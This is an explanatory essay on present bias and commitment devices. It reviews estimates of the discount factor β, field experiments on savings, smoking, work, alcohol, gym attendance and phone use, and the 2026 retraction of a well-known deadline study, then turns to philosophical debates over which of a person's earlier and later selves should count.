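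Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, put the average β below 1. In *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (2021), Stephen Cheung, Agnieszka Tymula and Xueting Wang collected 81 estimates from 62 papers. The average was 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards, such as food and effort. The second figure is uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.51 to 0.85 and overlaps with the interval for money (0.74 to 0.90). They also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies are more likely to be published if they find a strong present bias. Correcting for this raised the overall average to 0.87.

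Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer (2021) examined 220 estimates from 28 articles, all from experiments that, like those in Nigeria and Malawi, let people divide a budget between dates. They too found present bias on average and a modest tendency to over-report it. Whether the reward was money explained more of the differences between studies than any other feature, but the gap between money and other rewards narrowed once they allowed for selective reporting. For money, the estimates also depended on how soon the "immediate" payment arrived, as we would expect if a payment tomorrow is not quite the same as a payment now.

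An average β of 0.87 would imply that a typical person needs $115 next week to give up $100 today, if dollars are treated as utility and δ is 1. Halevy's average student needed less than $104. The students had little reason to distrust him and no extra trip to make, which should both make waiting more attractive. This is one reason to treat the average as a summary of very different experiments, not a constant of human nature.

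Meta-analysis can correct for unpublished studies, but not for an assumption that the published ones share. If most researchers who study revisions assume that shocks are equally likely to make either week harder, and that assumption is wrong in the same way each time, combining 200 estimates makes the answer more precise but not more accurate. The work priced in later money is therefore more informative than you would expect from its small number of participants. Its β of 0.83 is close to the corrected average, and it comes from a design in which ordinary shocks distort the estimate much less.

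The drift towards the immediate option is the most dependable finding in these experiments. It is clear for food, fairly clear for work and faint for money, and it appears in experiments with quite different weaknesses. But the evidence is about groups. It shows that people who revise a plan lean, on average, towards what is pleasant or easy now.

### How much one person's revisions reveal

Pension schemes and software usually have to make decisions about individuals. Suppose the grocery company wanted to know which customers habitually abandon their plans. It would not learn much from one delivery. If the correlation between deliveries is 0.33, a customer whose unhealthy swaps are one standard deviation above average this time is likely to be only a third of a standard deviation above average next time.

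Repetition helps, provided each revision is a stable tendency plus independent noise. With n deliveries and a correlation of r between any two of them, the share of the variation in customers' *average* revision that reflects a stable tendency is

n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

To raise the reliability to 80 per cent, the company would need about eight deliveries if the correlation r is 0.33, and 16 if it is 0.2. In the work experiment, where the correlation was zero or negative, repetition might never produce a useful ranking of the participants.

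Even a reliable ranking shows only who keeps revising in the same direction, not why. A customer who swaps fruit for crisps in 12 weeks out of 16 could be present-biased. They might also order after dinner, when salad seems appealing, and receive the food before lunch, or have a teenager who won't eat the fruit. To find out, the company would have to vary the time of ordering or ask who eats the food.

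## Commitment devices and everyday behaviour

The grocery company could also ask customers whether they would pay to give up the chance to swap items on the doorstep. A customer who says yes seems to expect to make a swap that they would now rather prevent. In the standard model, extra options can't harm people whose later choices will match what they want now, so anyone who pays to have fewer options must expect a mismatch. Much of the field research on commitment devices rests on this inference. But it doesn't show what causes the mismatch, and people who decline to pay may have the same problem.

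### Who would pay to be bound

Suppose the four people choosing between $100 in week 4 and $110 in week 5 can pay in week 0 to lock in the $110. As before, Ann would pay up to $9 if she is sophisticated and nothing if she is naive.

Ben would also pay if he knew he was going to become less patient and valued the lock by his present patience. To him, the lock is worth $4.50 measured from week 4, or about $3.70 after four weeks of discounting at 0.95. His preferences really do change, and he pays to stop himself from acting on the new ones.

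Uncertainty works the other way. Suppose Ann knows there is some chance, q, of a bill like Carol's, which would make the $100 worth $120 to her. Without the bill, the lock gains her 0.9 × (110 − 100) = $9. With the bill, it costs her 0.9 × (120 − 110) = $9. The lock is therefore worth

9 × (1 − q) − 9 × q = 9 × (1 − 2q)

| Person in week 0 | Most they would pay for the lock |
|---|---|
| Ann, sophisticated, no chance of a bill | $9.00 |
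| Ann, sophisticated, one chance in four of a bill | $4.50 |
| Ann, sophisticated, an even chance of a bill | Nothing |
| Ann, naive | Nothing |
| Ben, foreseeing his change and judging by his present patience | About $3.70 |
| Carol, knowing that a bill is possible | Nothing; she would pay to keep the choice open |

A refusal is therefore weak evidence. Giné and colleagues add that people may turn down a commitment device simply because it is badly designed.

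People may accept a commitment device for other reasons. They may want to keep money from relatives or please the person making the offer, or they may misunderstand the offer. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, they may pay for commitment just to avoid the effort of resisting temptation.

### Savings and smoking in the Philippines

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin describe a savings account they designed with a rural bank on the island of Mindanao. Clients chose a date or a target amount and couldn't withdraw their money until they reached it, except in emergencies such as a hospital stay or a death in the family. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, so clients earned nothing extra for accepting the restriction.

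The researchers surveyed 1,777 existing or former clients and offered the account to a randomly chosen 710 of them. Of these, 202 (28 per cent) opened one. Most (140) chose a date and the rest an amount. The most common purpose was a celebration such as Christmas or a birthday. Among those who opened an account, 167 also paid a small fee for a locked money box to which only the bank had the key. The box was easy to break, so it served mainly as a reminder.

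After a year, people assigned to the offer had increased their savings at the bank by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than the control group, a difference equal to 81 per cent of their initial savings. That average includes everyone who declined. If the offer affected only those who opened an account, about a quarter of the group, it raised their savings by an average of roughly 1,700 pesos. The effect varied a lot among them. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that evaluates development programmes, only about half the clients had put money into the account after twelve months.

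Ashraf and colleagues had also asked the clients hypothetical questions about receiving money now or later. Women who were less patient in choices involving the present than in choices between future dates were significantly more likely to open the account. Men showed a similar but statistically insignificant pattern. Such answers can come from present bias or temptation, but also from discount rates tied to calendar dates, greater uncertainty about the future, or careless responses. Ashraf and colleagues argue that only present bias and temptation would make people want a commitment, so the link between these answers and opening the account supports those two explanations.

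This is a good argument against carelessness as an explanation, because carelessness shouldn't predict who opens a bank account. It is less conclusive about the other explanations. A woman whose husband or relatives claim any cash in the house might prefer money now in the survey, because it is safer in hand, and also want an account that nobody can empty. The increase in savings doesn't settle the matter either. The account came with a named goal and a certificate, and Ashraf and colleagues accept that setting money aside for a purpose may explain part of the effect.

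Smoking is a better test, because relatives' claims on a person's money don't explain a wish to quit. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the same region an account that paid no interest. After six months, smokers got their money back if they passed a urine test for nicotine; otherwise it went to charity. Of the smokers offered the account, 11 per cent signed up. Smokers offered it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at twelve months.

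If the offer helped only those who signed, it raised their chance of quitting by about 27 percentage points (0.03/0.11). Yet most of them underestimated the problem they had foreseen, and they failed the test and lost their deposits.

This kind of partial awareness can leave people worse off than either full awareness or none. Suppose the gym member, for whom exercise takes effort worth 16 now and brings benefits worth 30 later, has a β of 0.4 but believes it is 0.5. She expects exercise to be worth −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1 on the day, so she signs up for a fine of 2 for going home. When the day comes, exercise is worth −16 + 0.4 × 30 = −4, so she goes home and pays the fine. She could have chosen a much bigger fine, but a small one looks more prudent if there is any chance that she will fall ill and have to pay it.

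The economist Anett John found something similar in another Philippine savings trial. Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* reports that 27 per cent of clients took an account that required regular instalments and 42 per cent took one that restricted withdrawals, although everyone had just received a free ordinary account. The instalment account raised average savings, but more than half of its holders defaulted and paid a penalty they had chosen. John concluded that many had picked penalties too small to hold them to the plan.

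### Work and alcohol in India

For *Self-Control at Work* (2015), Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan ran a year-long experiment with data-entry workers in India, who earned a set rate for the data they typed. On some days, workers could choose an output target. They earned the usual rate if they met it and half that rate if they missed it. For the same output, a target could only lower their pay, yet workers chose one above zero about 35 per cent of the time. Offering the choice raised average output by about 2 per cent, counting the days when workers declined it.

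The researchers also randomly assigned workers to different paydays. Output was about 8 per cent higher on paydays than at the start of the weekly pay cycle. Exponential discounting can't explain this, because a few days' delay should make almost no difference to someone with a plausible discount rate. Workers whose output rose most sharply towards payday were also more likely to choose targets, and their output benefited more.

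A foreseen change of values is unlikely to explain the link between the two behaviours, because those values would have to change every week in step with a randomly assigned payday. Ordinary bad days don't explain it either, because they would make a target less attractive. Present bias and costly self-control could each explain the link, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

Frank Schilbach's *Alcohol and Self-Control* (2019) reports a three-week experiment with 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai. The drivers visited a study office each day and took a breath test. Some chose between a fixed payment and a payment that was higher if they arrived sober. Most were willing to give up substantial sums for the sobriety incentive. Some chose it even when the fixed payment was larger than the payment for arriving sober, so they can't have chosen it simply because they expected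 to be sober and wanted more money.

When Schilbach assigned the incentives at random, drivers drank less during the day but not less overall, so they apparently moved their drinking to the evening. He found no clear change in how much they worked or earned, but their savings rose by about 50 per cent. The change in their income net of alcohol spending didn't seem to explain the whole increase.

That result suggests that drinking affects other decisions. Drinking may make someone more inclined to spend what is in his pocket. If so, intoxication is a passing state, like the hunger in the Amsterdam snack study, but the drivers tried to avoid it in advance. A taste shock in the usual sense gives people a good reason to depart from the plan, and nobody would pay to prevent it. The drivers behaved more like the addicts in Bernheim and Rangel's model, who pay to avoid cues.

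### People who commit in both directions

In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2021) tested whether accepting a commitment shows what researchers usually infer from it. They offered 1,248 gym members a choice between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they went to the gym at least a given number of times in the next four weeks. Many took the conditional offer, and it increased their attendance.

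The researchers also offered the opposite contract, which paid $80 only if the member went *fewer* than a given number of times. Hardly anyone should want this, and nobody should want both, yet about half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Some may have misunderstood the offer, guessed at what the researchers wanted, or chosen without much thought. Whatever the reason, up to half of the demand for the ordinary contract may be poor evidence about self-control. Accepting a contract was also little related to members' measured present bias or their awareness of it.

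The researchers measured awareness separately by asking members how often they expected to go to the gym if they earned various amounts per visit, and how much these incentives were worth to them. Let p be the payment per visit, b the later health benefit and A(p) the number of visits the person expects to make. The cost of a visit varies from day to day, and the person expects to go whenever it is below β̃(b + p), where β̃ is the β they believe they will have. In advance, each extra dollar per visit is worth

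A(p) + (1 − β̃) × (b + p) × A′(p)

where A′(p) is the number of extra visits that the dollar produces. The first part is the extra money on visits the person would make anyway. The second is the value of the extra visits. For someone who expects no present bias, this part is zero, because the extra visits are those that were only just worthwhile. Someone who expects to skip worthwhile visits values the push.

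For example, suppose a member expects to go 8 times without payment and 10 times at $5 a visit. If she expects no bias, the incentive is worth about $45 to her, which is $5 for each of the 8 visits plus an average of $2.50 for each of the 2 extra ones. If β̃ is 0.8 and the health benefit of a visit is $10, the second part of the formula adds 0.2 × 12.5 = $2.50 for each extra visit, where 12.5 is the average of b + p as the payment rises from 0 to 5. The incentive is then worth about $50 to her, and the $5 difference measures how much she wants to change her own behaviour.

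Unlike a contract with a penalty, a payment per visit doesn't charge people for staying away on a bad day, so uncertainty doesn't reduce what they are willing to pay for it. Comparing people's forecasts with their actual attendance then shows how much of their bias they fail to foresee. Carrera and colleagues estimated an average β of about 0.55 and an average β̃ of about 0.84, so members foresaw roughly a third of their bias.

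The two estimates have different weaknesses. People who underestimate how busy or tired they will be would also overestimate their attendance, making β look lower than it is. The extra willingness to pay doesn't have that problem, but someone who expected to care less about their health in future and wanted to prevent the consequences would also be willing to pay extra. A lasting change of that kind is improbable for most members over a four-week study, but it can't be ruled out.

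When the researchers gave some members information that made them more aware of their bias, demand for the commitment contracts fell. One possible explanation is that some people had signed because they wrongly thought they would meet the target, rather than because they understood their own bias. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering the contracts made members worse off on the whole, and that a payment per visit would have produced the same increase in exercise at a lower social cost.

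### The deadline study and its retraction

For more than twenty years, the best-known evidence that people recognise their own procrastination and partly control it was Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002). In one study, professionals on a course at MIT wrote three short papers. One class had evenly spaced deadlines and students in the other chose their own, with a grade penalty for missing them. In another study, 60 students proofread three texts over three weeks, with deadlines that were evenly spaced, self-imposed or all on the last day. The paper reported that many people set themselves early deadlines, and that in the proofreading study these helped, but less than evenly spaced ones imposed by someone else.

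Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the proofreading study with 124 participants. They couldn't obtain the original instructions, so they reconstructed the task from the article. They ran it online and doubled both the pay, to 20 cents for each error found, and the penalty for lateness, to $2 a day.

About nine in ten of the people who could set their own deadlines chose binding ones, on average 11.6, 7.8 and 4.2 days before the end. But the deadlines made no detectable difference to how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. Even in the group with evenly spaced deadlines, people handed in only 52 per cent of the tasks, whereas the original article implied that everyone had finished. An earlier version of the experiment, with 120 participants, had the same outcome. With about 40 people in each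 group, a comparison reliably detects only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so a modest benefit could still exist, but not one as large as the original article reported.

That article's data were not genuine. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026), who write the blog Data Colada, analysed the proofreading file, which Hyndman had received from Ariely's email account in 2006. In the group with a single final deadline, 18 of the 20 participants had a "twin" whose scores matched theirs on all three texts. Scores on one text barely predicted scores on the next, although the texts were nearly identical in difficulty. The three analysts concluded that someone had fabricated the data or severely tampered with them.

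*Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026), by Simonsohn and colleagues, examines grades from the course at MIT. For 36 of the 49 students who set their own deadlines, the final grade was the simple average of its parts, with full marks for participation. The other 13 grades differed from that average by whole numbers, and 12 of the 13 differences favoured the hypothesis that spacing out deadlines helps. Without these changes, the data no longer support the claim that students who spaced out their own deadlines did about as well as those with imposed ones.

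According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026), the journal retracted the study on 2 September 2026, after Wertenbroch asked it to. Wertenbroch says he never had access to the data and accepts that "much or all" of them are false. In *An Update* (2026), Ariely acknowledged serious anomalies and said his surviving records were not enough to explain them.

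Wertenbroch argues that the finding of a demand for commitment still holds, since other studies have found it and the replication found it for deadlines in particular. The replication supports him, but its figure of nine in ten should be read with the same caution as the gym contracts. Hyndman and Bisin didn't offer the opposite option for comparison, and a student who fills in three dates on a form may only be drawing up a timetable.

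The lack of any benefit is more informative. If present bias were the main reason people left the work undone, and the penalties were big enough, earlier deadlines should have helped. Hyndman and Bisin point out that a deadline also has a drawback, because it removes the chance to do the task on a better day. People could lose no more than the study owed them, and many may have decided that correcting meaningless prose for 20 cents an error wasn't worth the trouble.

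Other experiments also give little support for deadlines. In a study by Nicholas Burger, Gary Charness and John Lynham, participants earned $95 if they logged 75 hours of studying in five weeks. More than 60 per cent succeeded without intermediate deadlines, and about 40 per cent with them. Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, found strong demand for self-imposed deadlines but no increase in the number of tasks students completed. Present bias was widespread, and biased students procrastinated when they had a single task but controlled themselves when they had several. Bisin and Hyndman later suggested that people put work off until close to the deadline and then fail because they have misjudged how hard the task is. Misjudging a task can therefore lead people to break a plan even when they have bound themselves to it.

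### Paying not to go to the gym

Outside experiments, the contracts people choose can show what they expect of themselves. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied the records of 7,752 members of three US health clubs over three years. Members on a monthly contract paid a flat fee of more than $70 and went 4.3 times a month on average. They therefore paid more than $17 a visit, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. On average, these members lost about $600 over their membership.

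A sophisticated person might choose the flat fee on purpose, because each visit is then free, which removes one reason to stay at home. The extra cost is the price of a commitment device. Behaviour at the end of the membership is harder to explain this way. On average, more than two months passed between a member's last visit and cancellation, and a person who has stopped going gets no benefit from free visits. Members on the monthly contract were also 17 per cent more likely to stay beyond a year than those who had signed up for a whole year, though they paid more for the right to leave at any time.

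Naive procrastination explains the delay well. Suppose cancelling takes effort worth $10, and each day of delay costs $2.33 in fees (a thirtieth of $70). A person with β = 0.8 compares a cost of $10 for cancelling today with a perceived cost of 0.8 × (10 + 2.33) = $9.87 for cancelling tomorrow. He decides to do it tomorrow, then makes the same comparison the next day. Someone with no present bias compares $10 with $12.33 and cancels at once. Forgetting about the fee would cause the same delay, though, and would look the same in the club's records.

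Bad luck can't explain why gym members go less often than they expected, because good and bad months should balance out across thousands of people. The error must be systematic. DellaVigna and Malmendier consider overconfidence the leading explanation, both about future self-control and about how efficiently one will fit exercise into one's life. Projection bias also fits, since people presumably join when they feel most enthusiastic about exercise and expect the feeling to last. In that case, their enthusiasm may have gone, and they may stay at home because they now prefer to. Only people who still wish they were going have a self-control problem, and researchers can't identify them from attendance records.

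Whatever their cause, such errors are profitable for the seller, which is one reason flat fees with automatic renewal are common.

### Habit and self-control on the phone

Someone who spends three hours a day on social media may have a habit, a self-control problem or both. A habit may be planned, as in Becker and Murphy's model, and a present-biased person can overuse something that isn't habit-forming. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song distinguished habit from self-control problems in *Digital Addiction* (2022), a twelve-week experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users.

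To measure habit, they paid a random group $50 for each hour it cut from its average daily use of social media, web browsers and YouTube over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, it was still 19 minutes a day below the control group's, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes below. Present bias alone would predict an immediate return to the old level. In the habit model, the payments had reduced the stock S, so people wanted to use their phones less.

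A change of preference could also last after the incentive ended. Some people may have found they preferred to spend their evenings another way, or learned that they missed little by being offline. But a change of preference need not fade, whereas a habit stock rebuilds as people start using their phones again. The shrinking gap therefore favours the habit explanation, though six weeks is a short time to tell a slow relapse from a small permanent change.

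The researchers could also test whether participants took their phone habits into account, because participants knew about the payments three weeks in advance. People who understood their habits would have cut back before the payments began, like Becker and Murphy's smokers expecting a price rise, but participants did little of this. Inattention to habit can also leave people using their phones more than they planned, though it is different from present bias.

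To measure self-control problems, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave another random group an app that let them set daily limits for each of their other apps. New limits took effect the following day, so people couldn't cancel one when tempted. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but most people did it, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or about 16 per cent, over the twelve weeks.

A sustained fall in phone use under self-imposed limits is stronger evidence of present bias than a single decision to accept a contract. Carelessness wouldn't produce a sustained fall, because someone who had set a limit by mistake could remove it the next day. Unexpected events don't explain it either, since they would give people a reason to leave their phones unrestricted. A foreseen change of values would have to recur every day to explain it. The most serious rival explanation is that people lose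 track of time and use the limit as a reminder, which would help even someone with no present bias. The research team varied how easily people could override a limit, and someone who only wanted a reminder wouldn't need one that was hard to override.

Participants also spent slightly more time on their phones than they had predicted, which suggests that they were only partly aware of their self-control problems. Combining these results in a model, the researchers estimated that such problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. That estimate depends on how the model extrapolates from the effect of voluntary limits to the effect of removing self-control problems, and on the assumption that people would endorse their remaining use. The 22-minute fall does not depend on either, but it measures only the effect of the limits people chose to set.

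## Whose preference counts when earlier and later selves disagree

The estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use comes from comparing what people do with what they would do if nothing tempted them. Calling the difference a problem assumes that the untempted choice is the right one. That may well be true, but neither the phone data nor an estimate of β can show it. Even a perfect estimate of β would only describe how much weight a person gives to the present, not whether anyone should defer to that weighting.

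Suppose we knew that Ann's β was exactly 0.9 and that no bill or bad news would ever reach her. One adviser thinks Ann judges best in advance, with no money in front of her, and wants to hold her to the $110. Another thinks people only appreciate a reward properly when they can have it, and wants to let her take the $100. The advisers agree on what Ann has chosen and will choose. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe both positions and conclude that patterns of choice can't settle the dispute.

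Bernheim and Rangel explain why Ann can't settle this herself by saying which of her choices should count. She would have to say so before the $100 was in front of her, so she would be judging from a distance, as she did in week 0. Her answer can't show that judging from a distance is best. Giving her answer special authority would also need a justification, and if that had to be another choice, that choice would need its own justification, with no obvious place to stop.

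### The long-run view

Most economists who use β and δ to evaluate policy either side with the more distant self or give some weight to every self's preferences. O'Donoghue and Rabin prefer what they call the long-run perspective, meaning what a fully informed person would wish now about their future behaviour. β drops out from this perspective, so a gym session that takes 16 units of effort and later brings 30 units of benefit is worth 14. A member who goes home loses 14, even if going home looked better to her at the door.

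They put this in a footnote and admit that such comparisons are problematic in principle, since the model assumes that a person's selves disagree. They also say that few of their results depend on them, because most of the outcomes they criticise are worse from all of the person's vantage points. When someone keeps postponing a task until it earns no reward, for example, we don't have to choose which self's preference counts.

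If each self cares only about the present and the future, as economists usually assume, the self who lives on the last day wants everything saved for that day. Bernheim and Rangel point out the odd result that, under unanimity, no plan counts as an improvement on consuming nothing until then, even for someone whose β is 1. Unanimity also can't settle Ann's case, because her selves disagree.

To side with week-0 Ann, we need a reason to regard a β below 1 as an error. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, traces how economists came to think they had one. Paul Samuelson, who introduced exponential discounting in 1937, denied that his formula had any connection to welfare. After Strotz's theorem, exponential discounting came to look like a requirement of reason, on the argument that only constant discounting keeps plans intact and that other people can exploit someone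 whose plans keep changing. Callender is not convinced, and argues that other patterns of discounting are often rational.

The exploitation argument proves too much. Suppose Ann and Ben are both naive and each holds a ticket for $100 in week 4. In week 0 a trader offers to exchange it for a ticket for $110 in week 5. Ann will pay up to $9 for this and Ben about $3.70. In week 4 the trader offers to reverse the exchange, and now Ann will pay up to $1 and Ben up to $6.50. If the trader charges the most they will pay, each ends up with the original ticket and about $10 less. If this shows that Ann is irrational, it shows the same of Ben, whose only fault was a change in his patience that he didn't foresee.

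The long-run view also corrects only β and leaves δ alone. Callender's example is someone who halves the value of a reward for every week of delay. This person would hardly ever save but would never break a plan, and under the standard theory their discount rate needs no correction. Ann needs only about 11 per cent more to wait a week, but the long-run view corrects her. If the worry is that people neglect their futures, the person in Callender's example needs correction more than Ann does.

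A β below 1 is sometimes correct, as it would be for someone facing Dan's risk. Callender notes that the economist Irving Fisher, who mostly shared his contemporaries' low opinion of impatience, accepted that poverty could make it partly rational. Callender suggests focusing less on curing such discounting and more on the conditions that make it sensible.

### Counting only uncontradicted choices

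Bernheim and Rangel try to evaluate people's situations without deciding which self is right. The analyst first decides which choices should count. Option x then ranks above option y (written x P* y) if, among those choices, the person never chooses y when x is available. They prove that this ranking can never form a cycle, and that no other criterion ranks more options without overruling some choice the analyst counted.

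Suppose we count only single, binding choices. Ann chooses the $110 in week 0 and the $100 in week 4, so neither ranks above the other. If the later payment were $112, she would wait both times, since 0.9 × 112 = 100.8, and the $112 would rank above the $100. Ben would need $118, because 0.85 × 118 = 100.3. The closer β is to 1, the smaller the range of later payments that can't be ranked against the $100.

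This seems a reasonable way to handle disagreement, but it treats Ann and Ben alike. The criterion doesn't rank $100 against $110 for either of them, so we can't use it to tell whether a broken plan was an impulse or a change of mind. It does better with Carol, because Bernheim and Rangel treat a passing state such as hunger as part of the outcome. If we treat her bill the same way, her two choices don't conflict.

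Things get worse if we also count choices that people make in stages. O'Donoghue and Rabin's sophisticated student used his coupon on the film worth 3 when one worth 13 was available, so the 13 doesn't rank above the 3. Bernheim and Rangel prove a general result for quasi-hyperbolic discounters. Plan x ranks above plan y only if

u(x₁) + βδ·u(x₂) + (βδ)²·u(x₃) + … > U(y)

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are what plan x provides in each period and U(y) is the usual quasi-hyperbolic value of y at the start. The left-hand side applies β again for each further period of delay. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, the film in week 4 would have to be worth more than 24 to rank above the one worth 3.

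If the periods are days, with β = 0.95 and δ = 1, a reward a month away must be about 4.7 times as large as one today to rank above it, and a reward a year away must be about 135 million times as large. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the criterion may then be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement.

They therefore consider leaving out the staged choices. For an ordinary saving decision, they prove that the best plan is then whichever one looks best at the first moment, which is close to the long-run view if that moment is short. But the first self gets this authority because later selves can't make some of the choices. Suppose we add a cent, to spend in week 0, to Ann's $110. By week 4 she has either had the cent or not, so she can no longer choose between the $110 with the cent and the $100 without it. Only week-0 Ann can make that choice, and she takes the $110. So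 the $110 with the cent ranks above the $100, whereas without the cent there is no ranking. Bernheim and Rangel trace the first self's dominance to a lack of information. Nobody can choose past consumption, so no choice reveals how a later self feels about it, but this missing evidence doesn't make the first self's judgment any better.

A sounder reason for discounting a choice is evidence that the person misunderstood it. Bernheim and Rangel's example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road and get hit by cars coming from the right. We can tell this is a mistake without knowing what the pedestrians want, because they plainly weren't attending to the traffic. Bernheim and Rangel also argue from neuroscience that repeated drug use damages the brain's ability to forecast rewards when familiar cues are present, and that we should therefore set aside choices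 made around those cues.

Present bias itself isn't a mistake under this test, since Ann knows exactly what $100 and $110 are. The plan can also fail the test, as when projection bias leads someone who has just eaten to order the wrong meal for later.

### Objections to the planner

The economist Robert Sugden goes further and objects to the search for what people "really" want. According to Thoma's (2020) summary of his critique, most behavioural economists who try to avoid paternalism belong to a "New Consensus" that relies on latent preferences, and therefore assumes a rational agent hidden inside each person. Sugden doubts that this agent exists. When psychology fully explains a choice, he sees no reason to expect that removing the psychological influences would reveal consistent preferences. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he proposes that we value people's opportunities to get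 whatever they turn out to want, even if those wants are inconsistent.

Thoma argues that the critique doesn't defeat Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, provided that we rethink why we defer to people's choices. That seems right, since the criterion ranks options by what people choose and makes no claim about a hidden agent. Sugden's alternative also has trouble with commitment devices. Week-0 Ann wants the opportunity to lock in her $110, while week-4 Ann wants the opportunity to take the $100. Providing either opportunity removes the other, so counting opportunities still requires deciding between Ann's selves.

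In *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman deny that inconsistency shows someone has made a mistake, and doubt that planners could correct the mistake even if it did. A planner would need to know how biased each person is, how much they already restrain themselves, and whether they would stop if someone else took over. Whitman had earlier compared a person's selves to neighbours in a dispute over noise. The impulsive self harms the patient one, but a rule that restrains the impulsive self harms it too, and it isn't obvious which self should bear the harm.

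The practical objection has some support, since the gym commitment contracts left members worse off on average by the researchers' estimate. But it is an objection to planners who act uninvited, and it is much weaker when the restriction was the person's own idea, as with the phone limits and the sobriety payments. It also doesn't help someone who has promised to enforce a restriction decide what to do when the person asks to be let off.

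### The young Russian's promise

Parfit (1984) gives the best-known case of this kind in *Reasons and Persons*. A young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise not to consent, even if he himself asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

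The long-run view can't settle this. The middle-aged man isn't choosing something because it is immediately available, so there is no β to remove, and what he would "wish now" about his whole life depends on which decade we call now. Like Ben, he has had a lasting change in what he values.

According to Parfit, most of us believe that people can always release us from a promise we made to them, as long as they are of sound mind. In his example, a general orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to ignore any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. But a smoker who makes us promise to refuse him cigarettes and then begs for one can't release us, because addiction clouds his judgement. Odysseus, tied to the mast, can't release his crew for a similar reason. The Russian's judgement is sound in middle age, so his wife can think herself still bound only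 if she believes that she made the promise to someone else, the young man she married, who no longer exists to release her.

Parfit finds this way of thinking natural and offers it partly to describe what the wife feels. He considers the objection that people could escape any obligation by announcing that they have become someone new. A man who robbed a bank this morning could say that his past self did it, but others could more plausibly reply that he did it himself. Parfit adds that there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins. That may be tolerable in a marriage, but a court or a hospital would need firmer ones. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989), a reply in the journal *Analysis*, argues that the moral consequences of Parfit's view are more complex than he envisages and that living by it might be far harder than he allows.

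Reversing the story shows one of the difficulties. Suppose a young landowner despises the peasants, fears that age may make him generous, and has his wife promise to stop him from giving anything away. Few readers would want her to keep that promise when he softens at fifty. The two cases have the same structure, so much of the sympathy for the young socialist probably comes from his ideals, and little from his being the earlier self.

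Parfit also argues that we can rationally care less about our distant future, because we have fewer psychological connections with the person we will be in forty years. He says this kind of discounting seldom applies to the near future, since our links with tomorrow's self are not much closer than our links with next month's. His argument therefore doesn't defend present bias, which applies from the next period onwards and then grows no stronger. Parfit also thinks that a boy who starts smoking acts morally wrongly, because he treats the old man he will become much as he treats other people's ageing parents. He writes that future selves, like future generations, have no vote.

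### Giving each self a vote

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), gives them one. He compares a person whose values change to a group whose members disagree, and proposes that the person choose by a weighted average of what past, present and future selves value. Suppose that the young Russian values giving the land away at +10 compared with keeping it, the middle-aged man at −6 and the old man he will become at −2. If their weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is

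0.3 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.4

and he should keep the land. If the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is +1.2, and he should give it away.

Pettigrew discusses reasons for giving some selves more weight, such as how much they have in common with the present one, but such reasons don't yield exact numbers. The method also needs a common scale, and comparing the young man's +10 with the older man's −6 is at least as hard as comparing the strength of two strangers' feelings.

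Still, averaging can separate Ann from Ben, which Bernheim and Rangel's criterion can't do. If each week's self has equal weight, five of Ann's six selves from week 0 to week 5 favour the $110, all but the one in week 4. Ben's new impatience lasts, so the selves who share it eventually outnumber the ones who didn't. But the result can depend on what we count. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar proposal, to follow the ranking that a person usually has and ignore the exceptions. If we count the dates from which Ann could look at a given payment, she is patient on nearly all of them. If we count how often she faces each kind of decision, the impatient view could win, because so many everyday decisions are about what to do now.

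### Temptation from the inside

In the cases so far, the tempted person has either known better or changed their mind. Richard Holton argues in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) that temptation often works by changing the person's judgement. On his account, the gym member at the door no longer thinks she ought to go in, because she now believes that she has been overdoing it, that rest is part of training, and that one session makes no difference. Holton calls this *judgement shift*, and cites experiments in which children came to value a larger treat less while they waited for it. To the person being tempted, it can feel just like a sincere change of mind.

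If Holton is right, asking people at the time whether this is what they really want won't expose an impulse, because they will honestly say yes. The idea also changes what counts as weakness of will. Holton takes it to be giving up a resolution too readily, where a resolution is an intention formed to withstand inclinations the person expects to have. A strong-willed person can remind herself of her reasons but doesn't reopen the question, so her judgement has less chance to shift. Holton thinks this can be rational because people do better with a habit of not reconsidering under temptation.

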